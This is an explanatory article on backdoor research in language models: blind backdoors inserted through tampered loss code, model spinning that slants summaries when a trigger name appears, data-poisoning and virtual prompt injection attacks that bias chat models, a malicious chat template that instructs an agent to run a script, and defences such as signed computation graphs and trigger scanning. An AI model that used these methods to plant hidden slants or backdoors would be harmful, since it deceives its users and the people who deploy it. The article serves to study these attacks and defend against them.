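# Model spinning and propaganda-as-a-service: the backdoor research of Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov

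## What a backdoor is, and how training code can plant one

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor. The computer scientists Eugene Bagdasaryan (who later spelled his name Bagdasarian) and Vitaly Shmatikov studied such attacks together at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York. One attack they devised is model spinning, in which a language model slants what it writes whenever the input contains a chosen name. Before that, they worked on the more general problem of how an attacker could plant a backdoor without ever seeing the model.

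### Training, triggers and adversarial examples

The models in question are neural networks, which are long calculations with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the process that sets the weights. The training program gives the model a batch of examples that come with right answers, such as labeled photographs, and uses a formula to compare the model's answers with the right ones. The result is a single number, the loss, which falls as the answers improve. The program then computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly. A component called the optimizer adjusts the weights by a small step against the gradient, which lowers the loss a little. The program repeats this with new batches, usually many thousands of times. Because training adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss, anyone who can change how the loss is computed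 can change what the model learns to do.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-framed glasses as the administrator. Engineers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on examples kept out of training, and if nobody in those examples wears the glasses, the backdoored system scores as well as a clean one. This distinguishes a backdoor from older kinds of data poisoning, which the owner can notice by the drop in the model's overall accuracy.

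Almost anything can serve as a trigger. Early work on images used small patterns of pixels. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers for language models that range from a meaningless token, such as "cf" at the start of a sentence, to a writing style, such as mock-Elizabethan English in an exam question.

For most triggers, someone who knows the trigger has to add it to the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a way around this while working on federated learning, in which thousands of phones each train a copy of a model on private data and send only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one compromised phone, picked for one round of training, could replace the shared model with a backdoored version that reached 100%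 accuracy on the attacker's task.

The most important backdoors in that work had a semantic trigger, a feature that occurs naturally in inputs. For example, an image classifier might label every purple car a bird, or a keyboard app might complete a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose. Ordinary users who know nothing of the attack activate the backdoor when they photograph the car or type the sentence, so the attacker doesn't need to be present.

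A backdoor differs most clearly from an adversarial example, the better-known way of fooling a neural network, in that the attacker changes the model. To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the model alone and alters the input, often invisibly, until the model gets it wrong. He exploits the boundaries the model already draws between classes, whereas a backdoor attacker moves those boundaries during training. A backdoor gains him little if he still has to add a pattern of pixels to each image. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, he must then corrupt the model and also change the input, when a good adversarial example would work on an untouched model. With a semantic trigger, the backdoor becomes the easier attack because he no longer has to change the input. For example, to make self-driving cars read a certain advertisement as a stop sign using adversarial examples, he would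 have to doctor hundreds of billboards in public view. A backdoor with the advertisement as its trigger works in every car that runs the model, without any further action from him.

### An attack through the loss

In federated learning, the attacker trains a model himself. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, describes an attacker with much less access. He alters only the code that computes the loss, inside a library that other people use. He knows roughly what they use the library for, what sort of data they have and which model designs they favour. The paper calls the attack blind because he does not see the actual data, the settings, the training run or the finished model. It is a supply-chain attack, since the victim trains the model himself, on his own clean data, using the corrupted library.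 Gao and colleagues sort backdoor attacks into six routes and judge that poisoning the code requires the least access and could reach the most victims.

Loss code is a good place to hide a backdoor, partly because large libraries compute the loss in many places, each fitted to a particular model and task. This was true of fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, then the three most popular projects built on PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. Their automated tests checked the shape of the loss (its dimensions as an array) but not its value, since exact results vary with hardware and random numbers. That left human review to catch a malicious change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put their attack into a copy of the transformers library, and the altered copy passed all of the project's unit tests. Because the copy was their own, no outside reviewer had a chance to catch the change, and they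 acknowledge that inspecting the code can reveal this type of backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat a backdoor as a second task that a model learns alongside its main task. Earlier researchers had mostly treated it as one fixed mistake, in which the model gives the same label to any image with a certain pattern. For an ordinary input x with the correct answer y, the main task requires the backdoored model θ* to satisfy θ*(x) = y. For an input x* that contains the trigger, the backdoor task requires θ*(x*) = y*, where y* follows from a rule the attacker chooses. The rule may be "always answer hen", but it may also depend on the input, and then the second task can be entirely different from the main one.

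Engineers often train one network for several tasks, but they normally give each task its own output. A backdoor has to share the main task's output, and the two tasks require different answers wherever the trigger appears. A semantic trigger must therefore be rare. If half of all film reviews mentioned the chosen name, a model could not rate reviews correctly and also rate every review with that name positive.

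Seeing the backdoor as a task also tells the attacker what to write. The corrupted code computes the main loss as usual. It then adds the trigger to inputs from the same batch, labels them by the attacker's rule, and computes a second loss on the result. An attacker who wants to get past a particular detection method can include a third. The code passes one number back to the rest of the training program:

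total loss = α₀ × main loss + α₁ × backdoor loss (+ α₂ × evasion loss)

The optimizer, which nobody has tampered with, lowers this number exactly as it would lower an honest loss.

The coefficients α are hard to choose. If the backdoor gets too little weight, the model never learns it; if it gets too much, performance on the main task suffers and the victim discards the model. The right balance depends on the data and the model. An attacker who runs the training can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker cannot measure how any value performs or correct a bad choice after releasing the code. Even a well-chosen constant may be a poor compromise between conflicting tasks.

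So the code finds the coefficients itself during training, using the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA). MGDA computes the gradient of each loss separately, then searches for non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible.

A toy case shows why minimizing the length of the sum is sensible. Suppose the model has only two weights, the main loss has the gradient (1, 0), and the backdoor loss has the gradient (0, 2). With coefficients a and 1 − a, the sum is (a, 2(1 − a)) and its squared length is a² + 4(1 − a)². This is smallest when 2a = 8(1 − a), so a = 0.8. The main loss therefore has a coefficient of 0.8, the backdoor loss has 0.2, and the combined gradient is (0.8, 0.4).

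A small step of size s against the combined gradient lowers each loss, to first order, by s times the dot product of the combined gradient with that loss's own gradient. For the main task the dot product is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.8, and for the backdoor it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so both losses fall by the same amount. Fixed coefficients of 0.5 each would have given a combined gradient of (0.5, 1), and the backdoor loss would have fallen four times as fast as the main loss. MGDA gives the task with the steeper gradient a smaller coefficient, and it can recompute the coefficients as the gradients change. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest weighted sum is zero, which is correct because no small step would then improve both losses.

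### The experiments

The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, from scratch with a backdoor meant to make it label any picture containing a certain nine-pixel pattern as "hen". Accuracy on the main task was 65.3% both with and without the backdoor. When the pattern was present, the backdoored model answered "hen" 99% of the time.

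They also started from a finished model with 69.1% accuracy and trained it further, as a company might in a daily update. The nine-pixel pattern again did not reduce accuracy on the main task. A single-pixel trigger lowered it to 68.9%, and a physical trigger, a toy Android figure, lowered it to 68.7%. Both triggers worked 99% of the time. The training code used green and yellow rectangles in place of the toy, and the researchers then tested the real toy in photographs they took in a zoo.

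Another experiment added a second task to a model that counted the faces in a photograph, with outputs from "1" to "5 or more". A shop could install such a system to measure foot traffic without identifying anyone. When one particular pixel was off, the same outputs instead encoded which of four people was in the picture. The backdoored model recognized these people with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% for a clean model, while counting accuracy fell slightly, from 87.3% to 86.9%. The researchers tested only four people, and picked ones with more than 90 photographs each. The attack is also less blind than the others, because the code needs the identities of the people in the training pictures. It would have to read them from the image files' metadata or run its own face classifier.

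The experiment closest to the later work on spinning used a person's name as its trigger. The main task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor was to label any review positive if it mentioned Ed Wood, a film-maker with a reputation as the worst director of all time. To train the backdoor, the code replaced a random part of each training review with his name and marked the review as positive. The finished model labelled 98% of reviews containing his name as positive, compared with 53% for a clean model. Both models scored about 91% on the main task, but the backdoor had little chance to lower that score because hardly any test reviews mention Ed Wood. The paper also reprints two real, unaltered reviews on which the models disagreed. Both reviews are scathing and mention Ed Wood only as a standard for bad film-making, yet the backdoored model rated them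 positive, while the clean model rated them negative.

All of these are classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. None of them writes text.

The evidence for MGDA is thinner than the paper's wording suggests. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested it on a model that reads two-digit handwritten numbers and has two backdoors. One trigger makes the model add the digits and another makes it multiply them, so that 73 comes out as 10 or as 21. According to the text, MGDA beat fixed coefficients by at least 3% on the main task, but the table beside it gives accuracies of 96.04% and 94.48%, a gap of 1.56 percentage points. The gaps on the two backdoors are also below 3 points, at 1.44 for multiplying and 2.04 for adding. MGDA still came out ahead on all three tasks, and its main-task accuracy was even a little above the clean model's 95.76%. But the table includes only one fixed setting,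 equal coefficients for the three losses, and gives one figure per setting with no spread over repeated runs. The stronger argument for MGDA is that a blind attacker cannot know in advance whether equal coefficients, which did quite well here, will do as well on somebody else's data.

The attack uses more of the victim's computing time and memory, because each extra loss requires another pass through the model and MGDA also requires the gradients. The code can reduce this overhead by waiting until the model has nearly finished learning, as it did when training on ImageNet from scratch, or by attacking only one batch in ten. To notice the remaining overhead, the victim would have to know how long a clean run takes on the same machine with the same settings, and many popular frameworks don't provide that baseline.

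### A signed record of the computation

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested one defence from each of the three main families then known, and all three failed against this attack. They proposed a defence that monitors training instead of inspecting the finished model. As a model processes a batch, the software records every operation between the input and the loss in a computational graph, which it needs to compute the gradient. The blind attack runs the model again for each additional loss, and each extra run adds a branch to the graph.

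An expert would therefore build the graph of a clean training step once, check it, sign it and publish it with the model's code. The victim's software would compare the graph of each new loss with the signed one and require an exact match. It would have to do this at every training step, because attacking a fraction of the steps can be enough to plant a backdoor. Counting the loss functions in the graph would not be sufficient, because malicious code can calculate a loss without calling any of them.

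The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and has no access to the optimizer or the training settings. It also assumes that the expert who signed the graph made no mistake and that the attacker cannot alter the graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that code could evade the check if it updated the model without changing the graph, though they knew of no efficient way to do that without hurting the main task. The check also does not protect against poisoned training data, which leaves the graph unchanged. Mithridates, an audit method they proposed later, addresses that threat.

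### Compromises of machine-learning code in 2026

Attackers broke into machine-learning software several times in 2026. In the cases described here, investigators found ordinary malware but no backdoor in a trained model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes the two. Malware is code that runs on the victim's computer, perhaps as soon as they load a model file, whereas a poisoned model has learned a conditional behaviour stored in its weights.

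The incident closest to the blind attack involved PyTorch Lightning, a framework that runs the training loop for its users. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reproduces the advisory that the framework's maker, Lightning AI, first issued on 30 April. Versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to harvest credentials, and the company urged users to replace their access keys. The advisory does not mention tampering with models, but the company was still investigating. *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, by the security firm Safety, provides better evidence by comparing the files in the malicious version 2.6.3 with those in the clean 2.6.1. It attributes the changes in the training code to three months of legitimate development, on which the attacker had built. The attacker could have attempted a blind attack from inside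 the framework, but used the access to steal passwords and keys.

The Lightning case also casts doubt on the assumption that an attacker can change only the loss code. Someone who can slip credential-stealing code into a package can probably also change the optimizer or the program that checks the graph.

In October, LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models but does not train them, suffered a similar compromise. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, describe another case of credential theft. Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, had an intrusion in July, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

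One find from November looks more like a backdoor. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In some of them, a trigger phrase in the user's message causes the model to receive a hidden instruction to have an agent download and run a script. The instruction comes from the chat template, a small program stored with the model that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Nobody had trained the behaviour into the weights, so a user can remove it by rebuilding the file with the same weights and a clean template. Düzgün's detection tool looks for doctored templates and hidden bytes and never runs the model, so it would have missed a backdoor of the kind that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built.

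## How a spinned model is made, and how well it works

A news article can have many acceptable summaries, some kinder than others to a person it mentions. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) shows how an attacker can exploit this by training a model to prefer the kinder summaries whenever that person's name appears. The model still does its job, and the user sees no obviously wrong answer that would reveal the attack. An earlier version, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, July 2021), tested the idea only on a summarizer called BART. The full paper, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, added translation and free text generation.

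The attack cannot work on a task with only one right answer, because a backdoored model can't give an answer that is both correct and different from a clean model's. For example, the Ed Wood backdoor produced errors because it labeled scathing film reviews as positive. A backdoor in a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on would also produce errors.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attacker's extra requirement a meta-task. They define it as a test that returns 1 if the model's output has the property the attacker wants, such as positive sentiment, and 0 otherwise. A meta-backdoor makes the model's output pass this test when the trigger appears, while the model still does its main task. Model spinning means training a meta-backdoor into a model that writes text. They call the resulting model "spinned" rather than "spun" to match usage in public relations.

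The paper treats propaganda as biased speech, true or false, that appeals to emotion and draws attention to irrelevant things. This definition leaves out propaganda that works through argument. It is also easy for an attacker to meet, because a slanted summary has to be plausible but needn't be true or even grammatical. Plausibility can be enough because people often share a link without opening the article.

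### Training a slant without examples

The obvious way to teach a model to flatter a politician is to train it on articles that name her, each paired with a flattering summary. But a new politician or product may have few articles and no flattering summaries. Someone would have to write thousands of summaries by hand, because a model that could write them automatically is what the attacker is trying to build.

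Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead used a second model to score the summarizer's output during training. For sentiment, they used an existing classifier trained to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. Ideally, the summarizer would write a summary, the classifier would score it, and the training program would compute how to change the summarizer's weights to raise the score.

This fails when the summarizer chooses a word. For each position in the summary, the model produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure then picks one, usually a likely one. A slight change to a weight slightly changes the probabilities, but the procedure almost always picks the same word, so the score stays the same and there is no gradient for training to follow.

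Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the classifier does its calculations on embeddings. So instead of picking one word, the training program averages the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the summarizer gave them, and passes the average to the classifier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this average a pseudo-word.

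Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "hopeful" with the embedding (4, 1) and "gloomy" with the embedding (−2, 3). If the summarizer gives "hopeful" a probability of 0.3 and "gloomy" 0.7, the pseudo-word is

0.3 × (4, 1) + 0.7 × (−2, 3) = (−0.2, 2.4)

If a small change in the weights raises the probability of "hopeful" to 0.31, the pseudo-word moves to (−0.14, 2.38), a little closer to "hopeful", and the classifier's score can change with it. If the classifier received only the likelier word, that word would still be "gloomy" and the score would not change. The pseudo-word therefore lets the training program compute a gradient through the classifier and back into the summarizer. The program changes only the summarizer's weights. BART's real vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.

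The program also needs articles that contain the trigger. It takes an ordinary training article, finds a name that occurs in both the article and its summary, and replaces that name with the trigger in both places. Inserting the trigger only into the article works less well. The trigger then never appears in a summary during training, so the summarizer learns to leave the name out of its summaries, where an attacker promoting a politician would want it to appear.

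The total loss has four terms:

loss = α × (main task, ordinary articles) + (1 − α) × (slant, trigger articles) + 1/c × [α × (main task, trigger articles) + (1 − α) × (opposite slant, ordinary articles)]

- **Main task, ordinary articles:** this term keeps the model a good summarizer when the trigger is absent.
- **Slant, trigger articles:** this term is small when the classifier gives the summary the attacker's chosen label, such as "positive".
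- **Main task, trigger articles:** this term rewards the model for staying close to the original, unslanted summary, with the name swapped.
- **Opposite slant, ordinary articles:** this term rewards negative sentiment where the trigger is absent, so that the model doesn't become positive about everything.

For summarization, MGDA chooses α, the balance between the main task and the slant. The attacker sets c, which weakens the last two terms. Without those terms, 99.5% of summaries of trigger articles were positive, but they shared almost no words with the human-written ones. With c = 1, the summaries stayed close to the human-written ones, but only 43.1% were positive, hardly more than from a clean model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov settled on c = 4. They started from public models and ran each experiment on a single graphics card, aiming to finish within a day.

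### Results

The paper scores summaries with ROUGE, which compares them with summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ranges from 0 to 100. BLEU is a similar measure for translations that also counts shared phrases. For free text generation, the paper uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in real text. A perplexity of 26 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 26 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Meta-task accuracy is the percentage of outputs to which the classifier gives the attacker's label.

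The trigger in most experiments was the word "Bolshevik". The table shows Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results for sentiment. The first five rows are summarization datasets, and the quality figures are for inputs that contain the trigger.

| Task | Quality: clean → spinned | Target sentiment, clean model | Spinned, no trigger | Spinned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC news) | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.2 | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
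| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 42.2 → 40.8 | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% |
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | ROUGE-1 48.0 → 46.5 | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% |
| BIGPATENT (US patents) | ROUGE-1 40.1 → 39.9 | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% |
| Newsroom (38 publishers) | ROUGE-1 38.6 → 35.0 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% |
| Text generation (GPT-2) | perplexity 26.3 → 29.4 | 48.3% | 34.8% | 94.4% |
| German–English translation | BLEU 39.4 → 32.1 | 31.2% | 31.5% | 53.6% |
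| Russian–English translation | BLEU 29.7 → 25.2 | 34.5% | 34.5% | 48.1% |

On XSum, the dataset the paper studies most closely, the share of positive summaries rose by 24 points and ROUGE-1 fell by only 1.5. On Newsroom the attack mostly failed, adding 2.5 points of positive sentiment while lowering ROUGE-1 by more than 3. Sentiment shifted much more in GPT-2, which continues a text and has no source article to match. Translation quality dropped the most, because the texts were so short that changing one word could change the meaning of the whole.

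Other meta-tasks also worked on XSum. One used a classifier that judges whether a text supports a given hypothesis. With "success" as the hypothesis, the share of summaries that supported it rose from 14.6% to 43.4%. Insults rose by 13.4 points. The paper's introduction gives a typical gain of 20–30%, but the gains in its tables range from 2.5 to 57.5 points.

The effect also depended on the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried 15 names and phrases on XSum, and the gain in positive summaries ranged from 8.4 points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla". How common a name was in the data doesn't explain the difference, since "Mozilla" and "Minsky" were both rare and "Minsky" gained only 11.3. Three invented names, including "Marsha Mellow", gained 21.6 to 27.9 points, which supports the claim that an attacker needs no existing text about the subject. Most triggers gained either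 about 10 points or nearly 30. Those that gained nearly 30 lost at least 2 points of ROUGE-1, while those that gained about 10 generally lost less than 1. Training seems to have reached different compromises between slant and quality for different names, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

### What the scores miss

The same classifier was used to train the slant into the model and to measure it. A model trained this way can learn to write text that the classifier scores as positive but a human reader may not. The samples suggest that this happened. Two passages from the spinned GPT-2 use the word "fantastic" seven times between them, in phrases like "fantastic protection measures". One positive summary of a news story about an escaped lion calls it "a badass lion". These outputs read a lot like the insertion of fixed positive words, although the paper presents pseudo-words as a way to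 shift the model's whole choice of words instead.

Some other samples are closer to what a human spin doctor would do. The negative summary of the lion story adds that a lion had mauled a woman a week earlier. The article reports this, although it happened at a different park. The model slanted the story by choosing an alarming fact and leaving out its context.

A high ROUGE score doesn't show that a summary is true, as the paper acknowledges. One article, written before the vote, describes an election campaign in the Scottish town of Livingston. The model spinned toward "success" summarized it as a Labour victory in the general election. That summary scored 37.0 on ROUGE-1, while the clean model's scored 32.1. So "maintains accuracy" means only that the spinned summaries share about as many words with the human-written ones as the clean model's summaries do.

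Spinning also changed the model's output on text without the trigger. For patents, the share of positive summaries fell from 83.6% to 44.3% when the trigger was absent, and GPT-2's output without the trigger also became less positive. The likely cause is the loss term that rewards the opposite slant on articles without the trigger, which pushes the model toward negative text even if the clean model was mostly positive. Someone with a clean copy for comparison could notice a change that large without knowing the trigger.

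Longer training weakened the effect. After 300,000 steps on XSum, instead of the usual 200,000, ROUGE-1 on trigger articles recovered to 41.8, but only 49% of their summaries were positive, compared with 40% when the trigger was absent. An attacker who trains the model himself can stop earlier. The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. With MGDA, raising c from 4 to 8 cut the share of positive summaries from 65.3% to 55.8%, although this change weakens the pull toward the unslanted summary and would be expected to increase that share. Some of the differences between settings may therefore be due to chance.

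Even in the successful experiments, many summaries of articles containing the trigger name stayed negative. The effect depended on where the name appeared in the article, and some events are so grim that a coherent summary of them can't be positive.

A reader would still struggle to spot the spin in any one summary, because clean models change the tone of what they summarize too. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or older models on news interviews and product reviews. On average, about 22% of summaries differed in tone from their source, mostly by shifting to or from neutral. In the news interviews, a negative text became a positive summary less than 1% of the time, so a model that often did this for one name would stand out over many articles.

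### Whether slanted summaries change readers' views

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran no tests on readers and suggested user studies as future work. Later experiments instructed ordinary models to slant text, and the results give some idea of what a spinned model could achieve.

The closest match is an experiment in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). It involved 2,004 American adults, who each saw a mock page of search results about a disputed health topic, such as raw milk or water fluoridation. Every page on a topic listed the same balanced results, but some also had a 100-word AI summary of those results that covered only the benefits or only the harms. These one-sided summaries moved attitudes toward their own side by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, even though everything in them also appeared in the results below. Summaries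 of the harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of the benefits had no clear effect on either.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller effects for political slant. Its 1,912 participants read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in Wikipedia summaries or in factually accurate summaries written by GPT-4o. Compared with Wikipedia, summaries with a liberal framing moved opinions on related issues 0.21 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Summaries with a conservative framing moved them 0.11 points in the conservative direction, mainly among readers who were already conservative. Summaries that GPT-4o wrote without instructions to slant them also moved opinions 0.1 points in the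 liberal direction.

Both experiments measured opinions right after a single reading, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over months of slanted news. Both also used text from GPT-4o, which writes far better than the 2021 BART model, and neither tested opinions of a named person or company. But they show that a summary can sway readers without stating anything false.

Secrecy probably helps the attacker, because people who read a spinned model's output would get no warning of its bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, some of whom first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. ChatGPT was then less successful at changing their minds about economic policy.

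### The platform attack and real influence operations

The paper describes two ways to use a spinned model, a supply-chain attack and a platform attack. In a platform attack, the attacker runs the model himself and posts its output, such as slanted summaries of the day's news, on social media.

Early readers took up both ideas. In *Adversarial ML Attack* (October 2022), the security writer Bruce Schneier connected the work with "persona bots", fake members of online hobby groups who chat normally and occasionally post something political. The same month, the novelist Cory Doctorow brought the paper to a wider audience with *Backdooring a summarizerbot to shape opinion*, published on Pluralistic. The triggers are ordinary names, but he wrongly described them as hidden cues in syntax and punctuation that the attacker writes into an article.

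The platform attack made more sense in 2021 than it does now. The BART and GPT-2 models in the experiments could not follow an instruction to write favorably about someone, so an attacker had to train them to produce the slant. Current models write slanted text on request. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* makes this point, and notes that around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency needed a team of 400 people to produce almost 1,000 items a week.

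A Russian-linked operation was already working this way in 2023. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that copied articles from real outlets to make its invented stories about Ukraine look credible. On 20 September 2023 the site began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite the articles, which it had previously copied nearly unchanged. This was very nearly the platform attack that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had described, but it used a prompt instead of a backdoor. The site's operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, one of which described an article's tone as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine". Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, though other changes at the site may have contributed. In a survey of 880 Americans, the rewritten articles about Ukraine were about as persuasive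 as the older ones.

Operations that came to light in 2026 also relied on ordinary chatbots. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that produced comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported on a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russians ran a fake research center in Latin America. Antoniuk's (2026) *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* reports that they used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents. But much of what the center published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Huo's (2026) *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* adds that the operators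 also used ChatGPT for office work, such as writing updates for their bosses.

These cases come from a company that can see only how people use its own products, so they can't rule out that someone is running a spinned model elsewhere. Such a model would have no prompt that could leak, as DC Weekly's did, and no company could close the propagandist's account. But he could also avoid a ban by prompting an open model on his own computer, which is much less work than training a meta-backdoor.

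A prompt is useful only to someone who controls the model's input. An attacker who wants to slant the summaries a newspaper produces with its own model usually can't write the newspaper's prompts, so training the slant into the weights may still be worthwhile.

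## Checking a model or a training pipeline for spin

A newspaper that wants its own summarizer will usually download a model or a dataset that somebody else made and do only the last stage of training itself. If an attacker has tampered with the download, the danger depends on how much of the spin survives that stage.

### How much spin survives further training

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran three experiments with a victim who trains a summarizer on XSum, a collection of BBC articles. In the first, they poisoned the training data with summaries that a spinned model had written for XSum articles containing the trigger, keeping only those that were positive and fairly close to the human-written summary. In the second, they spinned a pre-trained model, which has learned to fill in missing words but not yet to summarize. They assumed the attacker could not see the victim's data, so they used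 a different collection of news. In the third, the victim received a finished, already spinned summarizer and trained it further on clean articles.

| What the attacker supplies | Positive summaries, trigger present | Gain over a clean model | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 53.7% | +12.5 points | −1.1 |
| Pre-trained model | 47.6% | +6.4 points | −3.6 |
| Finished summarizer | 44.8% | +3.6 points | −0.3 |

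A summarizer that the attacker spins directly gains 24.1 points on the same dataset. About half of that effect passed through the poisoned data, but only about a seventh of it, 3.6 points, remained in the finished summarizer. Further training on clean data therefore partly removes the spin. There is only one figure per experiment, so some of the 3.6-point gain could also be chance.

The data attack worked best, but an owner who counted words or looked for duplicates in the training data would have noticed it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added 79,960 poisoned examples to 204,045 clean ones, so about 28% of the combined set was poisoned. Each poisoned article would have contained the trigger and been a near copy of another article in the set. The experiment shows that poisoned data can spin a model, but it doesn't show how little poisoned data is enough.

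### Slant in larger language models

The BART model in those experiments has 140 million weights and can only summarize. Later researchers worked with chat models, which are far larger and follow instructions. An attacker no longer needs pseudo-words for these models, because he can get slanted examples from another chat model.

Jun Yan and colleagues introduced a method of this kind called virtual prompt injection. The attacker collects questions about a subject, such as a politician, adds an instruction to each, such as to describe the politician negatively, and has a capable model answer them. The attacker then deletes the instruction and keeps the questions and answers as training examples. A model trained on them behaves as if the instruction were still there.

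Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this method and four others on a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion weights. They assumed an attacker who controls all of training, such as a company that publishes a deliberately biased model for others to download. The subjects were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Another language model rated how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1. The clean model averaged 0.13. Virtual prompt injection raised this to 0.37, or to 0.48 when the training examples put the slanted answer after a normal one. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at 46%, so a buyer who relied on such a benchmark would not have noticed the bias.

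Attempts at a positive slant barely worked, and the lowest negativity score any method reached was 0.10. Das and colleagues suggest that the model was already positive about these subjects. They also found that the model assigned a lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which makes the positive answers harder to learn. The rating scale may be partly responsible, because any answer without negativity scores 0, so the scale can hardly distinguish a neutral answer from a flattering one.

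Virtual prompt injection needed much less poison than the 2022 data attack. Answers about OpenAI scored 0.51 with 5% of the training examples slanted and 0.49 with 100%. Das and colleagues write that most of the attacks grew stronger with more poison, but their scores for this one barely changed. When they trained the model on slanted answers that Llama-2 itself had written, the slant hardly appeared until every example was slanted. They think virtual prompt injection worked with less poison because its answers, written by GPT-4, were better.

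A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute concluded that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow, so the necessary share shrinks. The study did not test backdoors that slant a model's output. Das and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data in a small final stage of training, so their results don't show whether a fixed number of documents would also be enough to slant a large model.

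### Testing names one at a time

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test for people who can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. The test relies on a spinned model's unusually strong reaction to its trigger. The tester does not need to know what slant the attacker wanted.

1. The tester lists names that an attacker might have chosen.
2. For each name, he inserts it into every article in a test set and has the model summarize both the original and the altered articles.
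3. A sentence encoder, which is a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, converts the summaries into such lists. The tester measures the distance between the two summaries of each article and averages these distances for each name.
4. He looks for a name whose average is far above the others.

To decide what counts as far above, the test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). The tester finds the median M of all the averages, then works out how far each average lies from M. The median of those gaps is the MAD. A name with average distance x gets the index

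(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

and the test flags the model if any name's index exceeds 2.24. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

Suppose five names have average distances of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.60. The median is 0.22, and the gaps from it are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.38. The median gap (the MAD) is 0.01, so the last name has an index of 0.38 / (1.4826 × 0.01), or about 25.6. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same name would score only about 2.0 and stay below the threshold, because its large value raises both of them but barely affects the median and the MAD.

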